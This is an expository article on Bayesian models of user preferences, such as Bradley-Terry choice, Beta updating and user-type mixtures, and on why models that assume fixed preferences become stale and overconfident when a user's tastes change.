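# Bayesian Preference Models When Preferences Change

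## How a Bayesian model of preferences learns

A Bayesian preference model is a statistical model of what a person or population wants. It consists of a set of possible preferences, a probability for each, and Bayes' rule, which updates those probabilities whenever the person makes a choice. The model learns from choices because people make them often but rarely state their preferences. Economists use such models to estimate how travellers trade time against money, recommender systems use them to predict what a new user will like, and some AI assistants use them to infer what kind of answer a user wants. The ordinary form of the model assumes that preferences stay fixed, so if they change, it can assign a probability near 1 to a preference the person no longer has.

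### Utility and noisy choice

Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. People don't always choose the option with the higher utility. Someone who likes short answers will sometimes pick a long one, because the question was unusual or because they clicked without reading. If each choice were treated as proof of which option the person prefers, a single slip would contradict everything learned before it. A preference model therefore gives a probability for each choice a person might make, given an assumption about what the person wants.

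The most common formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry rule. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. For two options $i$ and $j$ with utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$,

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, so we can infer from choices only how much someone values an option relative to the alternative, not how much they value it in absolute terms.

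One way to read the rule is that the person always picks the option with the highest utility after a random error has been added to each. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) model users this way in *Agentic-Priors*. Each option has attributes, such as travel time and cost, and a list of weights $\beta$ says how much each attribute matters to the user. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its attributes plus an error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but slightly lopsided. For two options, this error yields exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. For more than two, it yields the multinomial logit, in which each option's probability is its own $e^{u}$ divided by the sum of $e^{u}$ over all the options, where $u$ is the weighted sum without the error. The weights represent the user's preference, so learning the preference means learning the weights. Fang and colleagues note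 that developers also use the rule to train reward models for language models from human judgements about which of two responses is better.

How noisy a person's choices are is a separate unknown. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual tastes, models this noise with a temperature $\tau$, dividing the utility gap by $\tau$ before applying the logistic function. A high temperature pushes every probability towards one half, and a low one makes the person's choices nearly deterministic. A user who takes the short answer 80% of the time may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or have a strong preference and choose carelessly. If the only options are ever "short" and "long", no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

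### Learning from a hundred choices

Suppose an assistant offers a user a short and a long version of each answer and records which one the user takes. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the user takes the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, $\theta$ is the logistic function of the short version's utility minus the long version's, so learning $\theta$ is equivalent to learning this utility gap ($\theta = 0.8$ corresponds to a gap of about 1.39).

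Bayes' rule needs a *prior*, which is the probability distribution over $\theta$ before the assistant has any choices to go on, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices for each possible value of $\theta$. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution over $\theta$ once the choices $D$ have counted:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

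The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a choice between two things. Beta($a$, $b$) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. If the user chooses the short answer $s$ times out of $n$, the likelihood is $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Multiplying the two gives the same form as the prior with larger exponents, so the posterior is Beta($a+s$, $b+n-s$), and updating only requires counting. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) interprets $a$ and $b$ as counts of earlier observations. Under this interpretation, Beta(1,1), which is flat between 0 and 1, is equivalent to having already observed one short choice and one long choice.

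The assistant starts from Beta(1,1), which has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If eight of the first ten choices are short, its posterior is Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 100 choices, 80 of them short, the posterior is Beta(81,21), with a mean of 81/102, or 0.79, and a standard deviation of 0.04. About 95% of the probability then lies between 0.71 and 0.87. The standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. Later choices also move the estimate less. A short first choice raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.67, while a long 101st choice lowers it only from 0.794 to 0.786.

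The assistant usually needs to forecast the next choice. The *predictive probability* is the probability of that choice averaged over the posterior, with each value of $\theta$ weighted by its plausibility. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) derives that this average equals the posterior mean in the Beta case, so the assistant gives a probability of 0.79 to a short choice next time. Averaging keeps small samples from producing extreme forecasts. In an example from *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023), which uses a flat prior, ten successes in ten trials give a predictive probability of about 0.92, lower than the 0.94 from 48 successes in 50 because there are far fewer trials.

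Counting alone works here because there is only one number to learn. With several attribute weights, the logic is the same, but the posterior has no such simple form, so statisticians approximate it, often by drawing samples from it, as *The Missing Coefficients* does.

### Updating over a list of user types

The second common form replaces the continuous $\theta$ with a finite list of possible users. Each entry $m$ on the list comes with a probability $P(c \mid m)$ for every choice $c$ that such a user might make. If $b(m)$ is the current probability that the user is of type $m$, then after choice $c$ it becomes

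$$b'(m) = \frac{b(m)\,P(c \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} b(m')\,P(c \mid m')}.$$

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) applies this formula to a recommender that has data on the types of users who visit but none on the current user. In its small example, there are two types, equally likely at the start. The first likes a certain category of content with probability 0.95, the second with probability 0.10. If the system recommends that category and the user likes it, multiplying each type's starting probability by its probability of a like gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.525, gives 0.905 for the first type and 0.095 for the second. The predictive probability of another like rises from 0.525 to 0.87.

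The system learns almost nothing from the other category, because the two types like it with nearly equal probabilities, 0.79 and 0.81. A like lowers the probability of the first type only from 0.500 to 0.494. An observation changes the probabilities of the types only to the extent that it is more likely under one type than the other.

Longer lists work the same way. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set up a flight-booking task with 624 possible users. Each user has a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, on each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each round, a simulated user picks one of three flights. The paper's reference program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users equal probability and applies Bayes' rule after every pick. Its accuracy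 on new sets of three flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five. The posterior after each piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next, as van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, their account of the same work.

The model's *hypothesis space* is the set of preferences that start with some probability. For the short-answer assistant, it is every $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and for the Bayesian Assistant, it is the 624 users. Bayes' rule can move probability between these preferences but cannot add new ones, because it updates by multiplication and a preference that starts at zero stays there.

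### Where a new user's prior comes from

A flat prior ignores what the assistant could have learned from other people. If most earlier users chose short answers, the next one probably will too. A *population model* bases the prior for a new user on earlier users' choices, and there are two main kinds.

A mixture model describes the population as a set of types, each with its share. The shares become the starting probabilities $b(m)$ for a newcomer. A hierarchical model gives every person a preference of their own and describes how those preferences scatter. In the version Arcanjo and colleagues describe, person $i$'s attribute weights come from a normal distribution,

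$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{\text{pop}}, \Sigma^{\text{pop}}),$$

where $\mu^{\text{pop}}$ is the population average and $\Sigma^{\text{pop}}$ says how widely people differ and which weights go together. The analyst estimates both from earlier users' choices, and the newcomer's own choices then pull the estimate away from the average.

The more alike earlier users were, the more choices it takes from a new user to move the estimate away from the prior. Suppose earlier users' choices gave the short-answer assistant a prior of Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 0.80 and the weight of ten choices. If a new user picks the short answer in two of the first ten choices, the posterior is Beta(10,10) and the estimate falls to 0.50. Starting from the flat prior, the same choices give Beta(3,9) and an estimate of 0.25. If the new user does prefer long answers, the assistant with the informed prior takes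 longer to learn it. After a hundred choices, the prior has little effect in either case.

Arcanjo and colleagues studied the case where no population data exist. They had a language model guess a new user's trade-offs, such as how much the person would pay to save an hour of travel, and centred a prior on those guesses. Across seven datasets of real choices, this prior raised accuracy before the first observed choice by 5 to 40 percentage points over an uninformed prior. On a score that penalizes confident mistakes, it did about as well as hierarchical models fitted to surveys of roughly 6 to 40 people, so a modest survey is enough to overtake it.

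*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), a system that uses a population prior to find out how a user wants a question answered (how formal, how detailed, with or without worked examples) in about five questions. CAPE first learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to occur together. For a new user, it keeps a posterior over a hidden variable that summarises the person. In one version, that variable is the user's type, and CAPE updates the posterior with the formula for types given above. It forecasts each preference by averaging over types, so an answer about one preference shifts the forecasts for all the others, including those CAPE never asks about. In one of the paper's examples, a user rejects a conversational tone, and CAPE next asks about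 formal definitions.

Bose and colleagues scored the resulting responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE, using a linear-regression version of its belief model, averaged 80.8 across four domains, compared with 68.5 for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. A baseline that asked no questions and assigned every user the population average is probably a more informative comparison. It scored between 72 and 82 across the domains, while CAPE scored between 77 and 87, so most of CAPE's score came from knowing the population. The users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues state that they did not test preferences that evolve.

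### Why the order of the choices drops out

In all these models, the order of the choices doesn't affect the posterior. The likelihood of a series of choices is a product with one factor per choice, and multiplying the factors in a different order gives the same result. For the short-answer assistant, any sequence of 80 short choices and 20 long ones leads to Beta(81,21), whether the long choices are scattered throughout or all come at the end.

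Keinan and Ben-Porat speed up one of their algorithms by grouping all sequences that contain the same recommendations in a different order, since they lead to the same final belief. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, treat this insensitivity to order as a test of good reasoning. They took a language model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, shuffled the first four rounds of evidence, and found no significant change in how often the model matched the Assistant's recommendation. This is the right test for that task because the simulated user's preference stays constant through all five rounds.

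The order of the choices doesn't matter because the model assumes that one fixed preference produced them all and that, given that preference, the choices are independent of each other. Arcanjo and colleagues define their weights as "the same in every task". Fang and colleagues describe the utilities in the basic Bradley-Terry model as static, though extensions let them vary with time. A model that makes this assumption is a *fixed-preference model*. Choices can still be unpredictable under a fixed preference, as when a user always has a one-in-five chance of taking the long answer.

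The link runs in the other direction too, by a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Call a sequence exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. As Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Everything Is Prediction*, state the result, an infinite exchangeable sequence always has the probability of independent draws from a single unknown law, averaged over some prior on what that law is. For short and long answers this means that the probability of any particular sequence with $s$ short choices in $n$ is

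$$\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\pi(\theta)$$

for some prior $\pi$. So an analyst who decides that the order of an open-ended run of choices carries no information has, knowingly or not, adopted a model with one constant $\theta$.

Assuming that a user's preferences stay fixed is sensible over five rounds of flight booking. But a hundred choices between short and long answers might span a year, and the resulting Beta(81,21) distribution doesn't record which choices were most recent.

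## How a fixed-preference model becomes confidently wrong

Suppose the user in the running example changes after the hundredth choice. Until then they took the short answer 80% of the time, and afterward they take it 20% of the time. The assistant holds Beta(81,21) and keeps updating it as before. Its estimate is now out of date and far too certain.

### Stale and overconfident estimates

An estimate is *stale* if it rests on evidence about a preference the person no longer holds. It is *overconfident* if its stated uncertainty is too small for its actual error. Statisticians check for overconfidence by measuring how often a model's intervals contain the right value. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a set of values with 95% posterior probability well calibrated if, given enough data, it contains the target value in 95% of samples. An overconfident model's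 95% sets contain the target value less often than that.

An estimate can be stale without being overconfident. After ten choices, eight of them short, the assistant's posterior was Beta(9,3), with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.94. If the user's rate of choosing short had then fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, all ten choices would have been out of date, but the interval would still have contained the new rate.

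An estimate can also be overconfident even when the user's preference hasn't changed. Suppose a logging error records every choice twice. After 100 choices, the assistant has counted 200, and its posterior is Beta(161,41). Its intervals are too narrow by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, so its 95% intervals contain the true rate only about 83% of the time.

### A hundred choices to get halfway

After the switch from 80% to 20%, the estimate is both stale and overconfident. Of the next $m$ choices, $0.2m$ are short on average, so the expected posterior mean is

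$$\frac{81+0.2m}{102+m}.$$

This equals 0.5 when $m = 100$. Because the prior is flat, the expected mean after $n$ choices at the old rate always falls to 0.5 after another $n$ choices at the new rate. A user who had made a thousand choices would need to make a thousand more. Chance has little effect here, since the number of short choices among the next hundred typically differs from 20 by about four, which changes the mean by 0.02.

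The table follows the posterior when the choices arrive in exactly their expected proportions.

| Choices since the switch | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(81,21) | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 20 | Beta(85,37) | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| 100 | Beta(101,101) | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 300 | Beta(141,261) | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| 1,000 | Beta(281,821) | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

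Twenty choices after the switch, the interval already excludes the old rate of 0.8, but it also excludes the new rate of 0.2 until more than 5,000 choices have passed. In between, the model is nearly certain of rates the user never had. For example, Beta(101,101) describes someone who doesn't care about length, but this user has always cared and only changed which length they preferred.

*BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a method for environments that change, reports the same failure in a simulation. The simulated rate moved smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 and back every 100 time steps, and each step produced 15 binary outcomes. Ordinary Bayesian updating settled on the average rate with an extremely low posterior variance.

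### Why uncertainty shrinks anyway

The law of total variance explains much of this. Let $D$ be the choices so far and $c$ the next one. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid D) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\theta \mid D, c)\,\big|\,D\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid D, c]\,\big|\,D\big).$$

The left side is the current variance. The first term on the right is the average variance after the next choice. The second is the variance in the posterior mean that the choice could produce, and it can't be negative, so the average variance after the next choice is at most the current variance. Nassar and colleagues conclude that if the environment changes, the posterior still narrows around a value that may be obsolete.

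That conclusion needs a qualification, because the expectation in the formula weights each possible next choice by the model's predictive probability, not by how often the user really makes it. At Beta(81,21) the standard deviation is 0.0398. A short choice would lower it to 0.0395 and a long one would raise it to 0.0402. The model gives the short choice a probability of 0.79, so the expected variance falls. But the user now takes the long answer four times in five, so the uncertainty grows slightly for a while. Along the path in the table, the standard deviation peaks at about 0.041 some twenty choices after the switch, then falls to 0.035 by the hundredth choice.

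So the law doesn't imply that every observation makes the model more certain, or that observations do so on average when the model is wrong. Some models do have the stronger property. Nassar and colleagues prove it for estimating the mean of a normal distribution whose noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known. If the prior variance is $\tau_0$, the variance after $N$ observations is

$$\tau_N = \frac{\sigma^2\tau_0}{\sigma^2+N\tau_0}.$$

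The variance formula doesn't include the observed values, so each observation shrinks the variance by the same amount whether it confirms the estimate or contradicts it.

The short-answer assistant comes close to this. After $n$ choices from a flat prior, its posterior variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(n+3)$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean. Since $\mu(1-\mu)$ is never more than 1/4, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.049 after 100 choices or 0.035 after 200, whatever those choices were. Beta(101,101) is the least certain posterior this model can have after 200 choices.

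### How evidence for a type builds up

A model with a list of user types has the same inertia, but it shows up differently. Take two types, one that picks the short answer with probability 0.8 and one that picks it with probability 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds between two types $A$ and $B$ is a running sum:

$$\log\frac{b_n(A)}{b_n(B)} = \log\frac{b_0(A)}{b_0(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(c_i \mid A)}{P(c_i \mid B)}.$$

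Every short choice adds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, to the log-odds in favour of the short-answer type, and every long choice subtracts the same amount. If the two types start out equally likely, 80 short and 20 long choices leave a surplus of 60 short ones, which makes the odds $4^{60}$, or about $10^{36}$, to 1 in favour of the short-answer type. After the preference switches, the surplus falls by 0.6 per choice on average, so returning to even odds takes about another 100 choices.

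The forecasts barely change for most of that time. Ninety choices after the switch, the surplus is down to six, but the odds still favor the old type by 4,096 to 1 and the predictive probability of a short answer is still 0.80. Twenty choices later, the odds favor the new type by 4,096 to 1. The Beta model's estimate moves gradually through rates the user never had, while the two-type model keeps forecasting the old preference and then changes abruptly to the new one.

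The wait is proportional to the length of the history, but it is not exactly $n$ when the types are asymmetric. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, the two types like a category with probability 0.95 and 0.10. If a user of the first type becomes the second type after 100 recommendations, it takes about 84 more to cancel the earlier evidence.

A type that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever choices follow, and rounding can have the same effect. If a program stores probabilities in standard double precision, a surplus of about 540 short choices rounds the long-answer type's probability to exactly zero. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities instead avoids this rounding error.

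### The least bad hypothesis

A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Both versions of the assistant are misspecified once the user has switched, because no fixed rate or type produces 80% short answers and then 20%. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied what Bayes' rule does in such cases.

Their main tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis $p$ fits a set of frequencies $f$:

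$$D(f \,\|\, p) = \sum_c f(c)\log\frac{f(c)}{p(c)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f\|p)$ is zero when the observed choice frequencies $f$ match the predicted probabilities $p$, and it grows as $p$ gives low probability to choices that happen often. If $f_n$ are the frequencies among the first $n$ choices, the likelihood of $p$ is proportional to $e^{-nD(f_n\|p)}$. If one hypothesis's divergence is larger than another's by a fixed margin $\delta$, its odds against the other are therefore multiplied by $e^{-n\delta}$. With enough data, nearly all the probability ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large.

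*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one point, and need not settle down within it. *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives a small example. An event has probability 1/4 under one hypothesis and 3/4 under the other, and it happens on every other trial, starting with the first. If the odds start even, each occurrence moves them to 3 to 1 in favor of the second hypothesis, and each non-occurrence moves them back to even. After a million trials, the model has learned nothing about which hypothesis is better.

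More often one hypothesis does win, but the posterior around it can have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the least bad value, but generally with the wrong spread. In their example, the model assumes observations scatter around an unknown mean with variance 1, while the real variance is $\sigma^2$. The model's interval has a half-width proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a correct one would be $\sigma$ times as wide. If $\sigma$ is 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the mean about 49% of the time, however much data there is. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the interval is too wide. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) concludes that, in general, coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal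 level. Coverage here means how often the interval contains the least bad value, which may itself be far from what the person currently wants.

Most of this theory assumes that one unchanging process generates the data, and a preference switch violates that assumption. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends the theory to some processes whose observations depend on each other. Fudenberg and colleagues go further and prove that the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the observed frequencies for every possible sequence of outcomes, including sequences from a process that varies over time.

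For the assistant, those frequencies are 100 short and 100 long, so the closest constant rate is 0.5. This rate makes the record about $10^{19}$ times more probable than a constant 0.8 or a constant 0.2 does. A rate of 0.8 for the first hundred choices and 0.2 for the second would make the record more than $10^{16}$ times more probable than a constant 0.5 does, but the hypothesis space doesn't include changing rates. The posterior doesn't show that a hypothesis is missing, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which discards the information about how poorly all the hypotheses fit. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* notes that a prior with all its mass on the model leads to a posterior with all its mass there too, even when the truth lies some distance outside the model.

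### Whether Bayes' rule or the model is at fault

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, blame Bayesian updating itself. When physicists make measurements that no version of their theory can explain, they don't become surer of the best-fitting version by collecting more of them. A Bayesian posterior does. The paper traces this to what the posterior optimises. Among all distributions $Q$ over the parameter, the Bayesian posterior minimises

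$$-\sum_i \int \log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta) + D(Q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. The first term averages the errors of individual parameter values, so $Q$ does best by piling up on the single best value. The alternative, the predictively oriented or PrO posterior, takes the average inside the logarithm:

$$-\sum_i \log \int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta) + D(Q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The averaged forecast now matters most. Under suitable conditions, the posterior narrows to a single value if the model is right and stays spread out otherwise.

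The standard reply is that Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it receives, and the fixed-preference model gives zero probability to change. Nassar and colleagues note that ordinary updating is a special case of tracking a moving quantity, the case in which the quantity stays put with certainty. Allow it to move, and the same rule behaves differently. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, compare the two directly. In their fixed model, a rate never changes. In their dynamic one, it keeps its value from one trial to the next with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes a fresh value from the prior $p_0$, so that before each observation

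$$p(\theta_t \mid D) = \alpha\, p(\theta_{t-1} \mid D) + (1-\alpha)\,p_0(\theta_t).$$

With a flat prior and $\alpha = 0.99$, the dynamic model's density at a rate of 0.2 is always at least 0.01 when the next choice arrives. Under the fixed-preference model's Beta(81,21), it is about $10^{-35}$. Starting from a history like this user's, roughly four long answers in a row would raise the dynamic model's probability of a recent change above one half.

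The reply is right about the switch from 80% to 20%, since a Bayesian who allows for change doesn't get stuck. But it helps only someone who already suspects that preferences change and has some idea of how. Yu and Cohen also show that allowing for change can make estimates worse when that suspicion is mistaken. On purely random sequences, the fixed model's estimate steadily improved, while the dynamic model's kept shifting in response to chance runs. A modeller can try to learn $\alpha$ from the data. In their simulations, an approximate procedure recovered it over sessions of 5,000 trials, which would take fifty years to collect at a hundred choices a year.

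A model of change can be wrong as well. The dynamic model assumes that preferences jump suddenly to unrelated values, so it poorly describes someone whose taste shifts a little every month. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) considers models that specify both how a hidden quantity changes and how it produces observations. It argues that people can rarely specify both parts correctly, and that an error in either can make the usual Bayesian methods overconfident again. The objection to Bayes' rule therefore applies to models of change too, and a still richer model would face the same objection.

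With the PrO posterior, the assistant would no longer be overconfident, but it would know no more than it did before the first choice. When each choice is scored separately, a mixture of rates gives the same forecast as a single rate equal to their mean. With 100 choices of each kind, the flat prior already gives the best possible forecast of 0.5, so the PrO posterior is the flat prior. The sum of the scores also ignores the order of the choices, so it can't be used to detect that the long answers came later. Shen and colleagues account for time in a version for quantities that change. In one step from the same starting point, its estimate moves no further towards a new observation than the ordinary Bayesian filter's does. In one dimension, its variance is at least as large, which leaves more room for later observations to move the estimate. The exact PrO posterior is also hard to compute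 because it is defined only by an implicit equation. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated directly.

The line between a bad rule and a bad model is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

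$$b_{\text{new}}(m) = b(m) + \gamma\,\big[\,b'(m) - b(m)\,\big].$$

Here $b(m)$ is the learner's current probability for hypothesis $m$, $b'(m)$ is the probability Bayes' rule would give it after the latest observation, and the fraction $\gamma$ shrinks as observations accumulate. When no single hypothesis is true, this learner's forecasts converge to the best mixture of the hypotheses, while a Bayesian's forecasts converge to the best single hypothesis. Bervoets and colleagues also show that ordinary Bayesian updating produces the same beliefs as this learner's if each hypothesis's forecast is first blended with the learner's current average forecast, so the improvement can be described as either a better rule or a better model. Their result assumes a process that never changes. Because the learner gives new observations less and less weight, it would be slow to follow a user whose preferences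 changed, just like the fixed-preference model.

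## What can have changed when choices change

An assistant sees only a user's choices, which can change for reasons other than a change in preference. Suppose a user who has chosen the short answer 80 times out of 100 now chooses a long one. Under the fixed-preference model, that choice had a probability of 0.21, so ordinary noise is enough to explain it. If the user chooses the long answer in eight or more of the next ten choices, noise is a poor explanation, because the probability of such a run under the model was about 1 in 4,600. But the run alone doesn't show that the user's taste has changed. They may be studying for an exam this week or have caught a mistake in a short answer.

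### Explanations that leave the preference alone

*Noise* is the variation that remains when neither the person's preference nor their circumstances change. A careless click, for example, has no effect on the next choice. A *passing mood or context* is a temporary state that pushes several choices the same way and then ends. Suppose a user studies one day in five, choosing long answers on those days and short ones on the rest. Over a year, about 20% of their answers are long, the same share as for someone who prefers short answers but picks a long one by mistake 20% of the time, at random. After a long answer, the second user's next choice is long 20% of the time, while the student's next choice that day is always long. This clustering is evidence of a passing mood or context rather than noise. If the assistant can tell which days are study days, it can fit one fixed preference for those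 days and another for the rest.

*New beliefs about the options* can change what a person chooses without changing what they value. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* describes someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi until they learn that it contains old fish. Both before and after the news, this person prefers eating fresh sushi to eating nothing, and eating nothing to eating old sushi. The news changes only their belief about which kind of sushi is on the plate. Suppose fresh sushi is worth 10 to them, eating nothing 0, and old sushi −20. If they think the fish is fresh with probability 0.95, eating has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If that probability falls to 0.05, the expected utility falls to −18.5 with the same values for the three outcomes.

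A user who finds that a short answer left out an important warning may switch to long answers because they now believe short answers are incomplete. The closest rival explanation is that their taste changed. One way to tell the two apart is to reverse the belief. If the user learns that short answers now include every warning and goes back to them, their taste for brevity probably did not change. A switch that appears only on medical questions, where warnings matter most, also suggests a change in belief rather than taste.

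The distinction also depends on what the model can describe. Lang and van der Torre point out that the preferences in the sushi case stay constant if the language has a term for freshness, but change if it can only express eating and not eating. An assistant that records only length will mistake every new belief about accuracy for a new taste in length.

With a *changed set of options*, the person has different alternatives but values the old ones as before. Suppose the assistant adds a medium answer that the user likes as much as the short one. Under the multinomial logit, the short, medium and long answers now have shares in the ratio 4 to 4 to 1. The short answer's share drops from 80% to 44%, but the user still picks it four times as often as the long one. A change in how much they like short answers relative to long ones would have altered that ratio. The ratio can mislead if the multinomial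 logit is wrong, since a real medium answer might take most of its share from whichever version it resembles more.

Options can also change while their labels stay the same. If a software release makes the short answers curt, many users will probably switch to long answers that same day, and offering the old short version should win them back. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a similar case in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same US adults three times over four years. One question asked about confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch. The wording stayed the same, but the president changed between the 2008 and 2010 interviews. Among people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, the 2010 answer carried 95% of the weight in predicting the 2012 answer, and the 2008 answer carried 5%. In the group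 interviewed from 2010 to 2014, all under one president, the second answer carried 57% and the first 43%. The lasting shift in the earlier group probably came from the new president, so it is weak evidence of whether people had become more trusting of presidents in general.

### Ways the preference itself can move

*Drift* is gradual movement of a preference within the hypothesis space, as when a user wants slightly longer answers every month because they are becoming an expert. In a *jump*, the preference takes a new value at a single changepoint, perhaps on the day the user starts a new job. The choices made between the old preference and the new one distinguish drift from a jump. For example, a user's rate of choosing short answers might fall from 80% to 20%, either in a steady slide or in a jump at what would be the slide's midpoint. If it was a slide, each choice during it adds on average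 about 0.08 to the log-odds in favour of drift. A slide lasting 20 choices therefore multiplies the odds by only about five, while one lasting 100 choices multiplies them by more than 2,000.

A *return to an earlier preference* is a jump to a value the person has held before. For example, a teacher might want long answers during term and short ones every summer. An assistant that tracks only length can't easily distinguish a return from a new preference that happens to match the old one. Tracking several attributes makes this easier. Suppose the teacher's summer preference was for short, informal answers without examples, and all three features return together. If a new preference were equally likely to be any of the eight combinations of length, formality and use of examples, it would match the old one only one time in eight.

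A *new preference type* is a pattern that none of the model's existing types describes. Suppose the model has two types of user. One picks short answers 90% of the time and worked examples 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. A user then keeps choosing short answers with worked examples. If the two features are independent within each type, both types give that combination a probability of 0.09. The closest rival explanation is that the user keeps switching between the two types, but the probability of each such choice would still be 0.09. A type that picks each feature 90% of the time would give it 0.81. One such user might be unusual, so the case for a new type gets stronger when several unconnected users show the same combination.

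More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A new job may change what a user believes about short answers, how often they are in a hurry, and how much detail they enjoy.

### Wrong all along or out of date

A choice that contradicts the estimate of someone's preferences can mean that the estimate was always wrong, or that it was right until the preferences changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction for databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). *Revision* takes in new information about a world that hasn't changed, while *update* brings the database into line with a world that has. Their example of an update is an instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%, which doesn't imply that the old figure was a mistake. They argued that the AGM postulates, a standard set of rules for rational revision named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors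 and Makinson, need drastic modification before they can describe update.

The two operations can lead to different conclusions from the same news. Suppose an assistant knows that a user likes either short answers or bullet points but not both, and then learns that the user likes short answers. If the user's preferences haven't changed, the assistant can conclude that they don't like bullet points. If the user has only just started to like short answers, they may have liked bullet points until now and may still like them.

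Lang and van der Torre apply the same distinction to a person's beliefs. Learning that the fish is old calls for revision, because it was old all along. Someone who gives up on a walk when it starts to rain has updated their beliefs, because it was dry before. The person's tastes haven't changed in either case. But the user's tastes are part of the world an assistant is trying to describe, so a change in them calls for an update.

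A fixed-preference model can revise its estimate of the user's preference, but it can't represent a change in the preference itself. It has only one $\theta$ for all times, so when the user chooses a long answer, its estimate for last year falls by exactly as much as its estimate for today.

A model that allows for change, such as Yu and Cohen's dynamic model, can do some of each. Take that model with a flat prior and a 1% chance of a jump, as before, and start it from Beta(81,21). The probability of a long answer is 0.206 without a jump and 0.5 with one. After seeing it, the probability of a jump is

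$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.206} \approx 0.024.$$

After a single contrary choice, the estimate of today's rate falls from 0.794 to 0.776, while the estimate of the earlier rate falls only to 0.787. The choice mainly supports a small revision, but it is also weak evidence that the estimate is out of date. Further long answers would strengthen that evidence.

Anyone using Katsuno and Mendelzon's operators must first decide which operation applies. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994), which modelled both operations in one framework, concluded that their notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. The probabilistic version doesn't require a decision in advance, but it does require a number for how often preferences change, such as the 1% assumed above.

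### How one preference change affects others

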